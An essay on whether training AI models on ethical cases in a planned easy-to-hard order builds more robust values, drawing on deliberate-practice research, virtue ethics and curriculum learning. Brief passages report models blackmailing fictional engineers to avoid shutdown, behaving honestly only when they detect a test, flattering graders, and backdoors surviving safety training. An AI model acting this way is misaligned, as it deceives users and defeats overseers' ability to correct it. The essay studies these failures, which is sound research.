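# Deliberate practice, curricula and the training of robust values in AI systems

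## What it means for training to build a disposition

Deliberate practice is the psychologist Anders Ericsson's term for practice on tasks just beyond present ability, with immediate feedback and repetition aimed at specific weaknesses. Machine learning has a partial counterpart in the curriculum, a planned order of training examples that usually runs from easy to hard. Most AI developers shuffle their examples rather than planning the order one by one. This choice could matter for AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend, because developers now train models on ethical cases as well as on facts and code. A model that works through those cases in a planned order might come to act well more reliably than one that sees them in random order, or the order might make no difference.

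### How developers train a language model

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that a computer uses to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) in a text. Training adjusts the weights by repeating one step a very large number of times. In each step, the computer compares a prediction with the token that actually came next, works out which small change to each weight would reduce the error, and makes that change. The gradient gives the direction of the change.

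Developers train language models in stages. Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, is a convenient example because its developers published the data for every stage. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) describe a pretraining stage of up to 5.9 trillion tokens, mostly web text and academic papers, followed by midtraining on 100 billion tokens that the team picked to strengthen mathematics, code and general knowledge. Developers use the word "midtraining" loosely. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) proposes a working definition of it as any phase between pretraining and the final fine-tuning, typically more specialized than pretraining and longer than the fine-tuning.

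At this point the model can continue a text, but it makes a poor assistant. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) defines three further stages that usually change that. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on prompts paired with good responses and learns to predict each response token by token. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses two responses to the same prompt, one chosen and one rejected, and shifts the model toward the chosen one. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, and training adjusts it according to the rewards they receive. The reward is simplest where a program can check the answer. For *Apertus 1.5* (2026), another open model, the developers compared mathematical answers with known solutions and ran the model's code against tests, rewarding the code only if it passed every test. Few ethical questions have answers that can be checked this way, so a person or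 another model has to judge the response.

For the larger version of Olmo 3, pretraining, midtraining and a short extension to longer documents took about 47 days, and the later stages took about nine, including repeated runs with different settings. Stages can also repeat. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, cites the published recipe for the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which used fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning, then fine-tuning again on the best answers from the previous stage, then more reinforcement learning.

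So developers already plan the order of the stages with care. Within a stage they normally shuffle the examples, because exact gradients take too much computation. An exact gradient requires a pass over the whole training set before each small change to the weights. For one standard image-recognition run, that would multiply the computation by 5,000, according to *Stochastic and Minibatch Gradient Descent*, a chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning. The computer instead estimates the gradient from a small batch of examples, and the estimate is right on average because the batch is random. A batch from the top of a sorted pile, containing only easy sums, would give a good gradient for easy sums and a misleading one for everything else. In practice the software reshuffles the dataset at the start of every pass and divides it into batches, so each example comes up once per pass.

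Theory partly supports this habit. Liu (2026), in *Random Reshuffling Dominates Stochastic Gradient Descent*, proved that reshuffling has a guaranteed convergence rate at least as good as that of drawing each example independently, and better in some regimes. The proof covers smooth convex problems, which are much better behaved than neural network training. It also compares only two random methods, so it doesn't show whether a well-chosen curriculum would beat both. Shuffling doesn't remove the effect of order either. *The Order Is The Message* (2026) reports that, even with random ordering, the sequence of examples accounted for more than four fifths of the size of the gradient over a pass. These effects cancel over many passes, but large language models usually make a single pass over their pretraining text, and it is less clear how well the effects cancel there.

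### Dispositions, and what makes one robust

A disposition is a stable tendency to act in a certain way across many situations, including ones that never came up in training. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) describes the simplest philosophical analysis and its problems. On this analysis, a thing is disposed to do M in circumstances C if it would do M were C to occur. A glass is fragile even if nobody ever strikes it, and a model could likewise be disposed to deceive auditors without ever having dealt with one.

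Two standard problem cases for defining dispositions apply fairly well to models. In the first, a fragile glass packed in foam survives a blow, though most people would still call it fragile. Similarly, a model with a harmful tendency may behave well as long as its instructions explicitly forbid the harm. In the second, a styrofoam dish makes a distinctive noise when struck, and a nearby man who hates styrofoam hears it and tears the dish apart. The dish breaks when struck, but not because it is fragile. A model that answers honestly only when a question looks like a test is in a similar position. Some philosophers reply that the packed glass isn't disposed to break when struck, only when struck without its packing. A trainer doesn't need to settle this dispute, because users can and do remove the instructions that forbid the harm.

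The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Ethics* (2003) explains that someone who deals honestly out of fear of being caught does not thereby have the virtue of honesty. Even a series of similar acts is weak evidence of a trait if the reasons behind them are unknown. Zare (2026), in *Functional Emotion Without Character*, applies this to AI, arguing that the same compliant answer can come from a stable grasp of the relevant value, a cue that an evaluation is under way, or a deliberate strategy of deception. Zare reserves the word "character" for systems that have much more, including a continuous history and an integrated model of themselves. A disposition in the weaker sense requires only the tendency, which an experiment can look for.

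There is some evidence that models have such tendencies. *EigenBench* (2025) prompted five language models to adopt each of five personas, such as "utilitarian" or "corporate", and scored the 25 combinations. The persona explained 79 percent of the variance in the scores and the underlying model 21 percent. The model therefore has some influence of its own, but a short prompt can outweigh it, which is partly what users want from a persona. Brown and Young (2026) report a clearer result from a toy setting in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. They trained small agents to reach an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze, then put them in mazes with pairs of objects they had not been trained on. A single score for each object predicted which of two objects an agent would reach more often in about 90 percent of the pairs held back for testing,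 although nothing in training had required such consistent preferences.

A robust disposition has three properties. First, it holds in new situations, especially out-of-distribution ones, which differ in kind from those used in training. Second, it holds under pressure, such as when a user argues or threatens, or when the wrong act would benefit the model. Agentic misalignment tests apply this pressure by putting a model in a simulated job where it can gain by blackmail or sabotage. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) notes that models from across the industry sometimes blackmailed fictional engineers to avoid a shutdown. Third, it survives further training on other things, which matters because developers rarely stop training a model after teaching it values. OpenAI reports on its alignment blog that models given reinforcement learning on beneficial traits became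 harder to steer toward harm through adversarial prompts or fine-tuning.

A disposition can be robust without being good, and a training method that makes dispositions last will make bad ones last too. Zare cites a 2024 experiment by Hubinger and colleagues in which planted bad behaviour survived supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training (training on inputs found by searching for ones that make the model fail).

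### The right answers for the wrong goal

Training that rewards the right behavior can still produce the wrong disposition. Suppose developers train a model to be honest using 1,000 questions. A human grader reads each answer, but an answer key decides the mark, so honest answers always score best. On 990 of the questions, the grader already believes the truth, so the honest answer is also the one the grader wants to hear. On the other ten, the grader is mistaken, and the two answers differ. A model that always tells the grader what the grader wants to hear scores 99 percent, which leaves training little to correct. After release, the same model agrees with people who hold false beliefs about a medicine or an investment.

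Researchers call it goal misgeneralization when a model's abilities carry over to a new situation but the intended goal does not. Pleasing the grader is a proxy goal that leads to the same acts as honesty in most training situations but to different acts elsewhere. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gave an early demonstration with a game-playing agent whose task was to collect a coin. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the coin was in the same place in every training level. When the researchers moved it, the agent ignored the coin and navigated competently to the old spot.

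*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) defines the failure by behaviour, as a case where a model is able to do what its designers intended in a new setting but acts consistently with some other goal. The definition doesn't require the model to have a desire, or even an internal representation of the goal. If two goals produce identical results in training, a trainer can't use those results to tell them apart. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) makes the general point that if the training environment is ambiguous between two goals, training may return an agent that pursues the wrong one elsewhere. A wrong goal can also survive training when the cases that would expose it are rare, a possibility that Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) treat formally in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*.

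Goal misspecification looks similar but needs a different remedy. If the grader's approval decides the mark instead of an answer key, flattery earns full marks on all 1,000 questions, and the fault lies in the feedback itself. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators but no better at being correct. Adding more questions on which the grader is mistaken would help when an answer key decides the mark, but it would make things worse when approval does, because each of those questions would reward flattery.

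### Four things a trainer can change

That contrast already separates two of the things under a trainer's control, namely which cases go in and what feedback follows. There are two more: the order of the cases, and what the cases and responses contain. A small training set makes the differences concrete. Here are ten cases in which an AI model has to respond well, in a rough order of difficulty:

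1. A shopper asks whether a jacket is waterproof. It isn't.
2. A user asks for a summary of an attachment that never arrived.
3. A student wants an essay to hand in as their own work.
4. A founder asks for an opinion on a business plan with a fatal flaw.
5. A user wants a former partner's home address.
6. A landlord wants an advertisement that leaves out the damp.
7. A model that keeps a firm's books finds its own earlier mistake, which nobody has noticed.
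8. The same model finds payments that look like fraud by the manager who instructs it.
9. A model reads that an engineer plans to replace it, and also reads emails that would make blackmail possible.
10. A family wants help to keep a terminal diagnosis from a grandmother.

The last three cases are ethically hard for different reasons. In case 8, the right response is difficult to find because the evidence is incomplete and the obvious person to tell is the suspect. In case 9, anyone can find the right response, but it is difficult to carry out under pressure. In case 10, thoughtful people from different families and cultures will disagree about the right response.

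The trainer changes only the order of the cases, presenting them as 7, 2, 10, 4, 1, 9, 3, 8, 6, 5 instead of 1 to 10. Each case still appears once, with the same wording, model response and mark.

A change of selection alters which cases appear, or how often. For example, the trainer might replace case 6, the landlord's advertisement, with one in which a user who has written a poor short story asks for an opinion and will also rate the answer. The new case stays in sixth position, its response follows the same written brief, and the same marking rules apply. Unlike the landlord's advertisement, it puts honesty in conflict with approval.

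The content of case 7 can change while its place in the sequence stays the same. In one version of the training data, the response corrects the error and reports it. In another, it also explains why the owner of the books needs to know. Both responses would earn the same mark.

Feedback is easiest to isolate in preference optimization. For case 4, the trainer has two responses, a blunt one that names the flaw and a kind one that hides it. Swapping the labels "chosen" and "rejected" reverses which response the model is trained to prefer, while the responses themselves stay the same.

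The separation is less clear in some kinds of training. A new case brings new text, so "the same content" can only mean text written to the same brief. In reinforcement learning the model writes its own responses, so a change in feedback soon changes what those responses contain. If a trainer picks each case according to the model's latest mistakes, feedback decides both selection and order. Deliberate practice combines selection, order and feedback on purpose. Working at the edge of ability affects selection and order, repeating weak points affects selection, and the coach's immediate correction is feedback. If a training programme built on that pattern beat ordinary shuffled training, a developer would have good reason to adopt it, but the result would not show that the order had contributed.

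The central question is therefore whether a copy of a model trained on ethical cases in a planned order, from easy to hard, acquires a better disposition than copies trained on the same cases in random orders. A better disposition here means acting well more often in out-of-distribution situations, under pressure, and after further training on something else. To isolate the effect of order, every copy must see each case the same number of times, with the same wording, responses and feedback.

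The plural "copies" matters, because one random order is a poor standard of comparison. AdamW, a widely used method for adjusting weights, carries a running average of recent gradients from step to step, so the influence of an example over a short stretch of training depends on where in the stretch it falls. Sweeney (2026), in *Optimizer Memory Makes Shuffle Order a First-Order Source of Fine-Tuning Noise*, fine-tuned a small language model on two different mixtures of mathematics and code, with 25 shuffles of each. At the highest learning rate (the size of each change to the weights), the gap between the mixtures was so small beside the noise from shuffling that a comparison of single runs had the opposite sign 44 percent of the time. These were differences in prediction error, not in ethical behaviour, but the same arithmetic applies to any score. For a conventional test with an 80 percent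 chance of detecting a real difference, Sweeney gives the number of runs needed on each side as about

$$n \approx 15.7\left(\frac{\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2,$$

where σ is the standard deviation of the score across shuffles and Δ is the true gap between the two methods. If a curriculum improved the score by exactly one standard deviation, an experimenter would need 16 runs of each method to detect it. For an improvement half that size, the number is 63.

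## Ericsson's deliberate practice and the evidence for it

The theory of deliberate practice comes mainly from research on musicians. In *The Role of Deliberate Practice in the Acquisition of Expert Performance*, Ericsson, Krampe and Tesch-Römer (1993) set out to explain why a few people become far better at something than others who have done it for just as long. The common explanation was innate talent, with practice bringing everyone up to a personal ceiling set by their genes. The three psychologists doubted that most people ever get near such a ceiling. They cite an older study of typesetters with about ten years' experience, who still improved their performance by 58 to 97 percent over 20 weeks under a bonus scheme.

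### What counts as deliberate practice

Ericsson and colleagues draw on laboratory studies of learning to list the conditions under which practice improves performance. The learner has to pay attention and try to improve, the task has to suit what the learner already knows, feedback has to be immediate and informative, and the learner has to repeat the same or similar tasks. Repetition without the other conditions achieves little. In an experiment on memorizing strings of digits, a participant who only kept rehearsing them barely improved, while another who found a better way of storing and retrieving them increased his score more than tenfold.

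Deliberate practice differs from both play and work. Play has no goal beyond enjoyment. Work, which here includes concerts and competitions, rewards good immediate results, so people stick to methods they trust instead of trying ones that might fail. It also offers few chances to repeat a particular task. A baseball batter may face 5 to 15 pitches in a three-hour game, and perhaps one or two will test a particular weakness. In three hours with a dedicated pitcher, the batter can face several hundred pitches. Ericsson later wrote that people who merely carry out routine work proficiently may not improve further.

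In the original account, a teacher diagnoses the student's errors, sets a sequence of exercises to correct them and decides when the student is ready for something harder. The student works on the exercises alone until the next lesson, and Ericsson and colleagues named this solitary work deliberate practice. They accept that a school can teach groups from a common curriculum, but they consider individual supervision better. As evidence, they cite a review by the educational psychologist Benjamin Bloom of experiments that randomly assigned students to a tutor or an ordinary class. The average tutored student performed at the 98th percentile of the conventionally taught students. But tutoring changes the tasks, pace and feedback together, so the result doesn't show which matters most.

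Ericsson and Harwell (2019), in *Deliberate Practice and Proposed Limits on the Effects of Practice*, describe what happens in the learner's mind. A violinist working on a passage needs a mental representation of how it should sound, which is difficult because the violinist can't yet play it that way. The violinist also has to hear the result accurately, compare it with the intended sound, and use the difference to set a target for the next attempt. At the weekly lesson, the teacher points out differences the student has missed, and the student's representations become more refined.

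Beginners often lack these representations. Researchers filmed children aged seven to nine practising alone and found that they couldn't recognize their own mistakes. The children played the piece through a few times and hardly improved. A learner can therefore get immediate feedback from the sound and still learn almost nothing from it.

The theory predicts that the more hours of deliberate practice a person has accumulated, the better that person will perform. Because this kind of practice takes full concentration, people can sustain only about four hours of it a day, so a late starter can't easily catch up by practising longer each day.

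### The Berlin musicians

Ericsson and colleagues tested the prediction at the Music Academy of West Berlin. Professors nominated violin students who had the potential for careers as international soloists, and ten of them took part as the "best" violinists. The researchers added ten "good" violinists from the same department and ten students from the music education department, which had lower admission standards and whose students would probably become teachers. Each student estimated how many hours a week they had practised alone in each year since taking up the violin, rated 22 musical and everyday activities, and kept a diary for a week.

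Of the 30 students, 27 gave practising alone the highest rating for relevance to their improvement. According to their diaries, the best and the good violinists both practised alone for about 24 hours a week on average, and the future teachers for about nine. But the best had practised more when they were younger, with an average of 7,410 hours alone by the age of 18, compared with 5,301 for the good violinists and 3,420 for the future teachers. Ten middle-aged violinists from two leading Berlin orchestras reported an average of 7,336 hours by the same age, almost the same as the best students.

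These totals depend on memory. The students overestimated their current practice by about five hours a week compared with what their diaries showed, but the error was similar in every group. The ratings only partly support the claim that deliberate practice isn't enjoyable in itself. Students rated practising alone 7.2 out of 10 for pleasure, below playing for fun but slightly above the average for all activities.

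A second study compared 12 expert pianists with 12 amateurs. By age 18, the experts had practised alone for an average of 7,606 hours and the amateurs for 1,606. The experts played set sequences of keystrokes faster on an electronic keyboard, and their lead grew when the two hands had to make different movements. Even among pianists in the same group, those who had practised more tended to be faster on these coordination tasks. But the experts did no better than the amateurs on two tests unrelated to music, matching symbols to digits and quickly pressing the correct one of two keys, so their advantage was specific to what they had practised. If virtue is partly a skill, as some philosophers hold, this is a reason to test a trained model on cases very different from those in its training.

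From these studies and a review of sport, chess and science, Ericsson and colleagues concluded that past and current practice can "largely" account for individual differences in ultimate performance, with exceptions for characteristics such as height. The best violinists had averaged more than 10,000 hours of practice by the age of 20, and the journalist Malcolm Gladwell made a simpler form of the conclusion famous as the "10,000-hour rule" in his book *Outliers*. Ericsson and Harwell reject the rule. They point out that Gladwell counted public performances and paid work as practice, and that about 25,000 hours would be a better estimate for winning an international piano competition.

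### How much of the difference practice explains

Psychologists usually report tests of the theory by squaring the correlation between practice and performance, which gives the share of the variance in performance that practice statistically accounts for. Hambrick, Macnamara and Oswald (2020), in *Is the Deliberate Practice View Defensible?*, give the example of a survey of 90 members of a Buenos Aires chess club. The correlation was 0.42, so practice accounted for about 18 percent of the variance in chess ratings. The players who had become masters reported needing from 3,016 to 23,608 hours of practice to reach that level. Ericsson and Harwell think part of this spread reflects years in which some players studied less seriously, but an almost eightfold range is hard to attribute to that alone.

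The largest test is a meta-analysis, a study that pools the results of earlier studies. Macnamara, Hambrick and Oswald (2014), in *Deliberate Practice and Performance*, screened more than 9,000 articles and pooled 88 studies with 11,135 participants. They counted as deliberate practice any structured activity that people undertook to improve, whether or not a teacher had designed it. Their *Corrigendum* (2018) raised the share of variance in performance explained by practice from 12 to 14 percent overall. The corrected figures by field are 24 percent for games, 23 percent for music, 20 percent for sports, 5 percent for education and 1 percent for professions.

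The figure for professions deserves little weight because it comes from only seven results and 321 people, in jobs as different as programming, refereeing and selling insurance. Other results in the 2014 analysis are more informative, although they use the uncorrected data. Practice explained 24 percent of the variance in highly predictable activities, such as running, and 4 percent in unpredictable ones, such as handling an emergency in an aircraft. Many ethical decisions are more like the emergency, because the situation changes while the person is working out what to do.

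The results also varied with how practice was measured. Practice explained 20 percent of the variance when researchers interviewed people about their past practice, 12 percent when they used a questionnaire, and 5 percent when the participants or a computer logged the practice as it happened. If poor memory merely added noise, better records should have raised the correlation. The drop suggests that successful performers may overestimate their past practice, or that interviewers lead them to. But the studies that used logs may also have differed in field and participants, so the drop isn't proof.

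In *The relationship between deliberate practice and performance in sports*, Macnamara, Moreau and Hambrick (2016) found that practice explained 18 percent of the variance in performance among athletes of different standards, but only 1 percent among those at national level and above. This is probably partly because nearly everyone at that level has practised a great deal, so differences in practice can explain less of the variance. Still, the result doesn't fit Ericsson and colleagues' claim that practice is closely related to differences even among elite performers.

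### Repeating the violin study

In *The role of deliberate practice in expert performance*, Macnamara and Maitra (2019) repeated the Berlin violin study in Cleveland with 13 students in each group. They recruited the best and the good violinists from the Cleveland Institute of Music, and the less accomplished ones from a neighbouring university's music department. Their main change was to make the study double-blind. The interviewers didn't know which group a student belonged to, and the students didn't know the purpose of the study or that the groups existed. The Berlin researchers had reported no such precaution. The Cleveland students also separately estimated how much of their practice consisted of activities designed by a teacher.

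| Group | Berlin: hours of practice alone by age 18 | Cleveland: hours of practice alone by age 18 | Cleveland: hours of teacher-designed practice by age 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 7,410 | 8,224 | 6,251 |
| Good | 5,301 | 9,844 | 6,821 |
| Less accomplished | 3,420 | 4,558 | 2,799 |

The less accomplished students had again practised much less than the others. The best students had practised less on average than the good ones, but the difference could easily be chance in groups of 13. Group differences in practice alone corresponded to 26 percent of the variance, compared with 48 percent in Berlin. The two percentages aren't quite comparable, because the Berlin figure compares the future teachers with the best and good groups combined, while the Cleveland figure compares all three groups.

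Teacher-designed practice was no better a predictor, at 23 percent, and the students rated it slightly less relevant to their improvement than practice alone. This is evidence against making a teacher essential to the definition, at least for students who have had about 15 years of lessons. They may have learned to do for themselves much of what a teacher does for a beginner.

Macnamara and Maitra offer several explanations for why their results differ from the Berlin study's, including bias in the original interviews, chance, and a higher standard of playing in Cleveland. The results fit a fairly modest reading of the theory, in which a large amount of practice separates serious violinists from less serious ones but doesn't distinguish future soloists from other serious violinists.

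### The dispute over the definition

Ericsson's main reply was that the critics had measured something other than deliberate practice. Ericsson (2016) objected that the sports meta-analysis counted group activities, competitions, play and even watching games on television. The published response, *How Important Is Deliberate Practice?* (2016), accuses Ericsson of contradictions and errors but agrees that longitudinal studies would help.

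Ericsson and Harwell make the complaint more precise by separating four kinds of practice:

- Deliberate practice is individual training under a qualified teacher, with a clear goal, immediate feedback and repeated attempts.
- Purposeful practice is solitary work on a particular weakness without a teacher's regular guidance.
- Structured practice is group training that a coach or teacher designs without tailoring it to each person.
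- Naive practice is simply doing the activity, for example playing tennis with friends.

Very few of the studies in the 2014 meta-analysis measured deliberate practice in this strict sense. Adding together hours spent on different activities can also hide the effect of one of them. In one study, international-level athletes reported eight times as many hours of individual coaching as state-level athletes, but the state-level athletes had spent nearly twice as many hours watching their sport on television. A total that includes both activities obscures the difference in coaching.

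Even a count of solitary practice hours can be misleading. Ericsson and Harwell describe a group of older professional pianists who had practised alone for about 58,000 hours but played no better than young experts with about 18,000. After finishing their training, the older pianists had mostly practised to maintain their level.

When Ericsson and Harwell kept only the studies that met their criteria for deliberate or purposeful practice, the share of variance rose to 29 percent, and to 61 percent after they corrected for unreliable measurement. The standard correction divides the share of variance by the reliability of both measures:

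$$R^2_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{r^2}{r_{xx}\,r_{yy}},$$

where r is the observed correlation, and r_xx and r_yy are the reliabilities of the practice estimates and the performance scores, on a scale from 0 to 1. Ericsson and Harwell assume a reliability of 0.6 for people's estimates of their practice. To get from 29 percent to 61, the performance scores need a reliability of about 0.8. If both reliabilities are 0.8, a value that Macnamara and colleagues used as an illustration, the same 29 percent becomes only 45 percent. Whether practice explains more or less than half of the variance therefore depends partly on how well people remember their childhood, which nobody has measured over such long periods.

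The critics answer that Ericsson's definition has changed. Macnamara and Maitra quote a 1998 article in which Ericsson wrote that the original definition covered activities designed by a teacher "or the performers themselves". In other articles, he wrote that deliberate practice requires a teacher. According to Hambrick and colleagues, Ericsson rejected 87 of the 88 studies in the 2014 meta-analysis, including some of his own that he had previously cited as evidence for deliberate practice. In *A response to Macnamara and Hambrick (2020)*, Ericsson (2020) listed five criteria for the original concept and supported each with quotations from the 1993 article.

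Ericsson was right that lectures, team sessions and television are a poor test of the theory. But as far as the published methods show, the study that made the theory famous did not measure deliberate practice in the strict sense either, because the Berlin researchers asked for all hours of practice alone, not just those spent on exercises from a teacher. Researchers have tested the broad version of the theory, which falls short of its strongest claim, but the strict version remains largely untested.

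### Why hours and skill cannot isolate the effect of practice

Even with an agreed definition, these studies could not settle how much practice achieves, because the people in them chose their own hours. Children who improve quickly get praise and better teachers, which encourages them to continue, while those who improve slowly often give up and never appear in a study of music students. Macnamara and colleagues quote the psychologist Robert Sternberg's suggestion that practice may be a proxy for ability, since people stop doing what they don't do well. Practice could then correlate strongly with performance even if an extra hour did little for the average person.

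Ericsson and colleagues acknowledged that the best teachers and institutions select the young people who already perform best, and that they hadn't designed their studies to test whether talented people practise more. They countered that deliberate practice is hard and not much fun, so people would have no reason to prolong it unless it worked. This is a fair reason to think practice helps, but it doesn't rule out a role for talent, because someone who gains more from each hour has more reason to keep practising.

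A weak correlation can mislead in the opposite direction. Hambrick and colleagues distinguish improvement within one person from differences between people. For example, suppose three pianists start from zero. Ana gains 10 points of skill for every 1,000 hours of practice, Ben gains 20 and Chloe 30. If Ana practises for 6,000 hours, Ben for 4,000 and Chloe for 3,000, they finish with 60, 80 and 90 points. The correlation between hours and skill across the three is negative, even though all of their skill came from practice.

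An experiment that randomly assigned people to different kinds of practice would avoid these problems, but researchers can't assign children to ten years of practice. The 2014 meta-analysis left out training experiments because it examined differences in accumulated practice. AI developers can give identical copies of a model different training, which removes differences in talent, motivation and dropout. They still have to change task choice, feedback and order one at a time to separate their effects.

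### Machine counterparts

None of the studies of hours and skill compared two orders of the same exercises, so they offer no direct evidence about order. The theory has more to do with choosing tasks and giving feedback than with following a fixed order. Harder exercises tend to come later, but only because the teacher keeps choosing exercises to suit what the student can do by then, so students with different weaknesses get different sequences. A curriculum that a developer fixes in advance for every model is closer to the group teaching that Ericsson and colleagues ranked below individual supervision. Ericsson's work therefore lends less support to an easy-to-hard list of ethical cases than the comparison with music lessons might suggest.

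Difficulty filtering is a closer counterpart. Suppose a model attempts each of 1,000 mathematics problems eight times. The trainer discards the problems that the model solves in all eight attempts or in none, and trains it on the rest. Some reinforcement learning methods compare the reward for each attempt with the average for the same problem, so the model learns nothing from a problem if all eight rewards are identical. If the model solves a problem with probability p and each attempt either passes or fails, the variance of the reward is p(1 − p). This is largest when the model succeeds half the time and zero when it always succeeds or always fails.

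The same approach could work for ethical cases such as the founder's flawed business plan. If the model sometimes points out the flaw and sometimes flatters the founder, the trainer can reward the honest answers and add more cases of that kind. The table shows how closely this and the other parallels hold.

| Ingredient of deliberate practice | Nearest machine counterpart | Where the match breaks |
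|---|---|---|
| A task just beyond present ability | Difficulty filtering, which keeps tasks that the model completes in some attempts and fails in others | Mixed results show that a task is difficult but not what the model lacks. In a disputed ethical case, they may only show that the graders disagree. |
| Immediate, informative feedback | A reward for each response, or a label for the better of two responses | The reward is often one number for the whole response, which doesn't identify the faulty sentence. It also has to come from a grader that deserves trust. |
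| Repetition aimed at a weakness | Replay of failures, in which the trainer brings back cases that the model got wrong or adds similar ones | A violinist works out what went wrong before trying again. A model may make another attempt without any diagnosis, or memorize the answer to a repeated case. |
| A teacher who diagnoses errors and sets the next exercise | A program or a second model that selects or writes new training cases | The program may see only scores. A music teacher can draw on centuries of experience with training methods, and nobody has comparable experience of training values in AI models. |
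| A mental representation of the goal | A reference answer, a set of written principles, or the model's own critique of its draft | A reference answer or a set of principles may stay outside the model, so success in training doesn't show that the model can apply the standard by itself. |
| Full concentration, with rest between sessions | No close counterpart | A model doesn't tire. Computing costs and damage to its other abilities limit the amount of training instead. |

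## The case for teaching values in order, from simple to hard cases

Ericsson's research gives little support for teaching ethics through a fixed list of cases ordered from easy to hard, but there are two other arguments for it. Some philosophers think that people acquire virtues much as they learn to drive or play the piano, by mastering simple tasks before difficult ones. Some machine learning researchers think that training on easy examples first moves a network's weights to a region where it learns more from hard ones. These arguments are independent, so one could hold for language models even if the other fails.

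### Virtue as a practical skill

Aristotle wrote that people become just by doing just acts, just as they become builders by building. In *Intelligent Virtue*, the philosopher Julia Annas (2011) develops the comparison and argues that only some skills are a good model for virtue. She thinks virtue is more like playing the piano, where the learner needs somebody to learn from and wants to improve, than like getting to work every morning, which soon becomes a routine that few people try to get better at.

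A beginner copies a teacher or follows a rule mechanically, but with experience comes to see the point of the rule and depends less on the teacher. For example, the rule "never say anything false" is enough when a shopper asks whether a jacket is waterproof. It helps less when a founder shares a business plan with a fatal flaw, because a reply could hide the flaw without saying anything false. Someone who understands what honesty is for would mention the flaw. Annas expects such a learner to handle new situations with actions that may look quite different from the practised ones but express the same virtue. AI developers want the same kind of generalization from value training.

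In *Virtue as a Skill*, the philosopher Matt Stichter argues that virtues actually are skills. Another chapter by Stichter, *Virtue as Skill*, explains why learners have to start with simple tasks. A learner driver has to start the car, then change gears, then reverse out of a driveway, and each step depends on success at the one before. Because attention is limited, a driver who still has to think about the gears can't watch heavy traffic properly. Practice makes the gear changes automatic and frees attention for the road. In the same way, a person who no longer struggles to tell the truth can concentrate on how a frightened patient is taking it.

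This explanation doesn't carry over directly to language models. A typical model does about the same amount of computation for each token however much it has practised, so mastering easy cases doesn't free any attention. A better argument is that hard tasks depend on easier ones. To handle the manager's suspected fraud, a model needs to report unwelcome facts, separate evidence from suspicion and work out whom to tell, and it could practise each in a simpler case first. The argument is strongest for reinforcement learning. With some methods, a model learns nothing from a case it always fails, so it may need to train on easier cases until it occasionally succeeds at the harder one.

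Liu (2026), in *A Developmental Approach to Virtue and Virtue Ethics*, adds that practice has to fit the learner's current stage. A stingy person can't fully understand generosity, because part of understanding it is enjoying it, which comes only with practice. Liu argues that the ancient Chinese philosopher Mengzi held a similar view, that people extend their compassion gradually. This supports choosing each case according to what the learner can do now, as a music teacher does.

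There is a little evidence that moral abilities develop in a typical order. Stichter cites work by the psychologist Darcia Narvaez and two colleagues on how children, adolescents and adults understand moral and prudential themes. They found support for the idea that moral motivation develops before practical wisdom. But a study of the usual order can't show that a different order would work worse, just as the fact that children learn to walk before they learn to read doesn't show that reading requires walking.

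The best-known objection to treating virtue as a skill is that virtue depends on motivation in a way that skill doesn't. A tennis player who makes a half-hearted effort is no less skilled, but someone whose kindness is half-hearted is less kind. Stichter replies that we can judge the performer as well as the performance. A surgeon who operates expertly only when in the mood is a bad doctor. This is a reasonable defence of the philosophical claim, but the objection still matters for AI training, because a curriculum could make a model very good at detecting fraud without making it any more likely to report it.

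Stichter accepts that practical wisdom fits the skill model less well. A chess player's aim is fixed, whereas a virtuous person has to judge which aims are worth pursuing and how they fit into a good life. The case of the family that wants to hide a grandmother's diagnosis is more than a harder version of the shopper's case, because people disagree about what a good outcome would be. Feedback is also a problem. According to *Comments on Stichter's The Skillfulness of Virtue*, Stichter's own account implies that people can acquire virtue only where the environment is regular enough and feedback is quick, clear and accurate. Disputed cases, which would probably come last in any curriculum, are the least likely to meet those conditions.

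The philosophers' progression also involves more than the order of cases. Annas thinks that a person with a virtue should be able to explain and justify particular decisions, while Stichter points out that chess masters and experienced nurses often can't explain their best judgments. If Annas is right, the content of a curriculum's later stages must change too, with responses that give reasons as well as harder cases. Stichter also suggests that people should practise resisting common moral failings, such as not helping when other bystanders are present. This mainly affects which cases a curriculum includes.

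### Starting small

In machine learning, the idea goes back to work on how children learn language. In *Learning and development in neural networks* (1993), the cognitive scientist Jeffrey Elman trained small networks on artificial sentences with clauses inside them. In an English equivalent, "The boys who chase the dog run", a network has to match the verb "run" to "boys", although "dog" is closer. Networks that had their full memory from the start failed to learn the task. They succeeded only when Elman severely limited their memory at first and then gradually relaxed the limit. With a short memory, a network can't use connections between distant words, so it first learns the simpler patterns among neighbouring ones.

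Elman's earlier *Incremental Learning, or The Importance of Starting Small* reported that networks could also succeed if they received the input in stages. Only this version is a curriculum, because the memory limit changes the learner, not the examples.

Other researchers soon disputed the need to start small. Rohde and Plaut raised the question in *Simple Recurrent Networks and Natural Language* (1997), and in a longer article in 1999 they reported that similar networks could learn from the full range of sentences from the beginning. They also found that starting small hindered learning as they made the artificial languages more like English by adding constraints on meaning. A simplified sentence may leave out clues that a richer one contains. The same could be true of ethical cases. A one-line question about fraud is easier to read than a folder of invoices and emails, but it may lack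 the details that distinguish fraud from a bookkeeping error.

### How easy examples could help

*Curriculum Learning* (Bengio, Louradour and colleagues, 2009) named the method and tested it on three tasks. In the simplest, a one-layer network learned to classify 200 examples in which some of the inputs were irrelevant. Examples were easier when more of their irrelevant inputs were set to zero. Networks trained on the easy examples first made fewer errors on new examples than networks trained in random order.

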